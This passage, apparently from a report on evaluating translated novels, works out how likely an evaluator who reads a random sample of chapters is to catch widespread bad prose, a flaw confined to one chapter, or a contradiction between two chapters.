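Sampling works well for faults that recur throughout a text. In the machine translations of novels, 41.7% of sections had a lot of poor wording, so a reader who picked five sections at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. In the human translations, 11.9% of sections had this fault, and the chance would be about 47%. Five sections are therefore usually enough to notice widespread bad prose, though not to measure it precisely. If quality varies twice as much from section to section, a reader needs four times as many sections to estimate the average equally well.

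An evaluator who reads only a sample of a text can easily miss a fault that occurs in one place. If one chapter of a 40-chapter novel contains a serious flaw, an evaluator who reads five chapters chosen at random has a 12.5% chance of reading that chapter.

A contradiction between two chapters is much harder to catch, because the evaluator has to read both. After the first of them turns up among the five, only four places are left for the second among the other 39 chapters:

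5/40 × 4/39 = 1.3%

Five chapters form 10 pairs, while the whole book has 780. If the novel had 20 such contradictions, the number for which the evaluator read both halves would be about 0.26 on average.

| Chapters read, out of 40 | Flaw in one chapter | Flaw in ten chapters, found at least once | Both halves of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 78% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 25% | 96% | 5.8% |
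| 20 | 50% | Over 99% | 24% |
| 29 | 72.5% | Over 99% | 52% |

Reading twice as many chapters roughly quadruples the chance of seeing both conflicting chapters, but that chance starts very low. The evaluator needs to read 29 of the 40 chapters to have a better than even chance, which saves little more than a quarter of the work. These are the best possible odds, because they assume that anyone who reads both chapters will notice the conflict.

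Readers are even less likely to catch a contradiction from short passages than from chapters. If the five passages from a 49,000-word book were 500 words each, they would cover about 5% of it, and the chance that they included both halves of a contradiction would be about one in 500.

An evaluator can improve the odds of finding particular faults by choosing some chapters deliberately. Reading the first and last chapters, for example, helps in judging whether the ending resolves what the opening set up. An evaluator with time for five chapters then has only three left for the other 38, and the chance of finding a flaw in any given one of those falls from 12.5% to 7.9%. The average score of the five would also no longer represent the book, since two of them were chosen for being unusual. It would make sense to report the scores for the first and last chapters separately and use only the random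 ones to estimate the quality of the middle.
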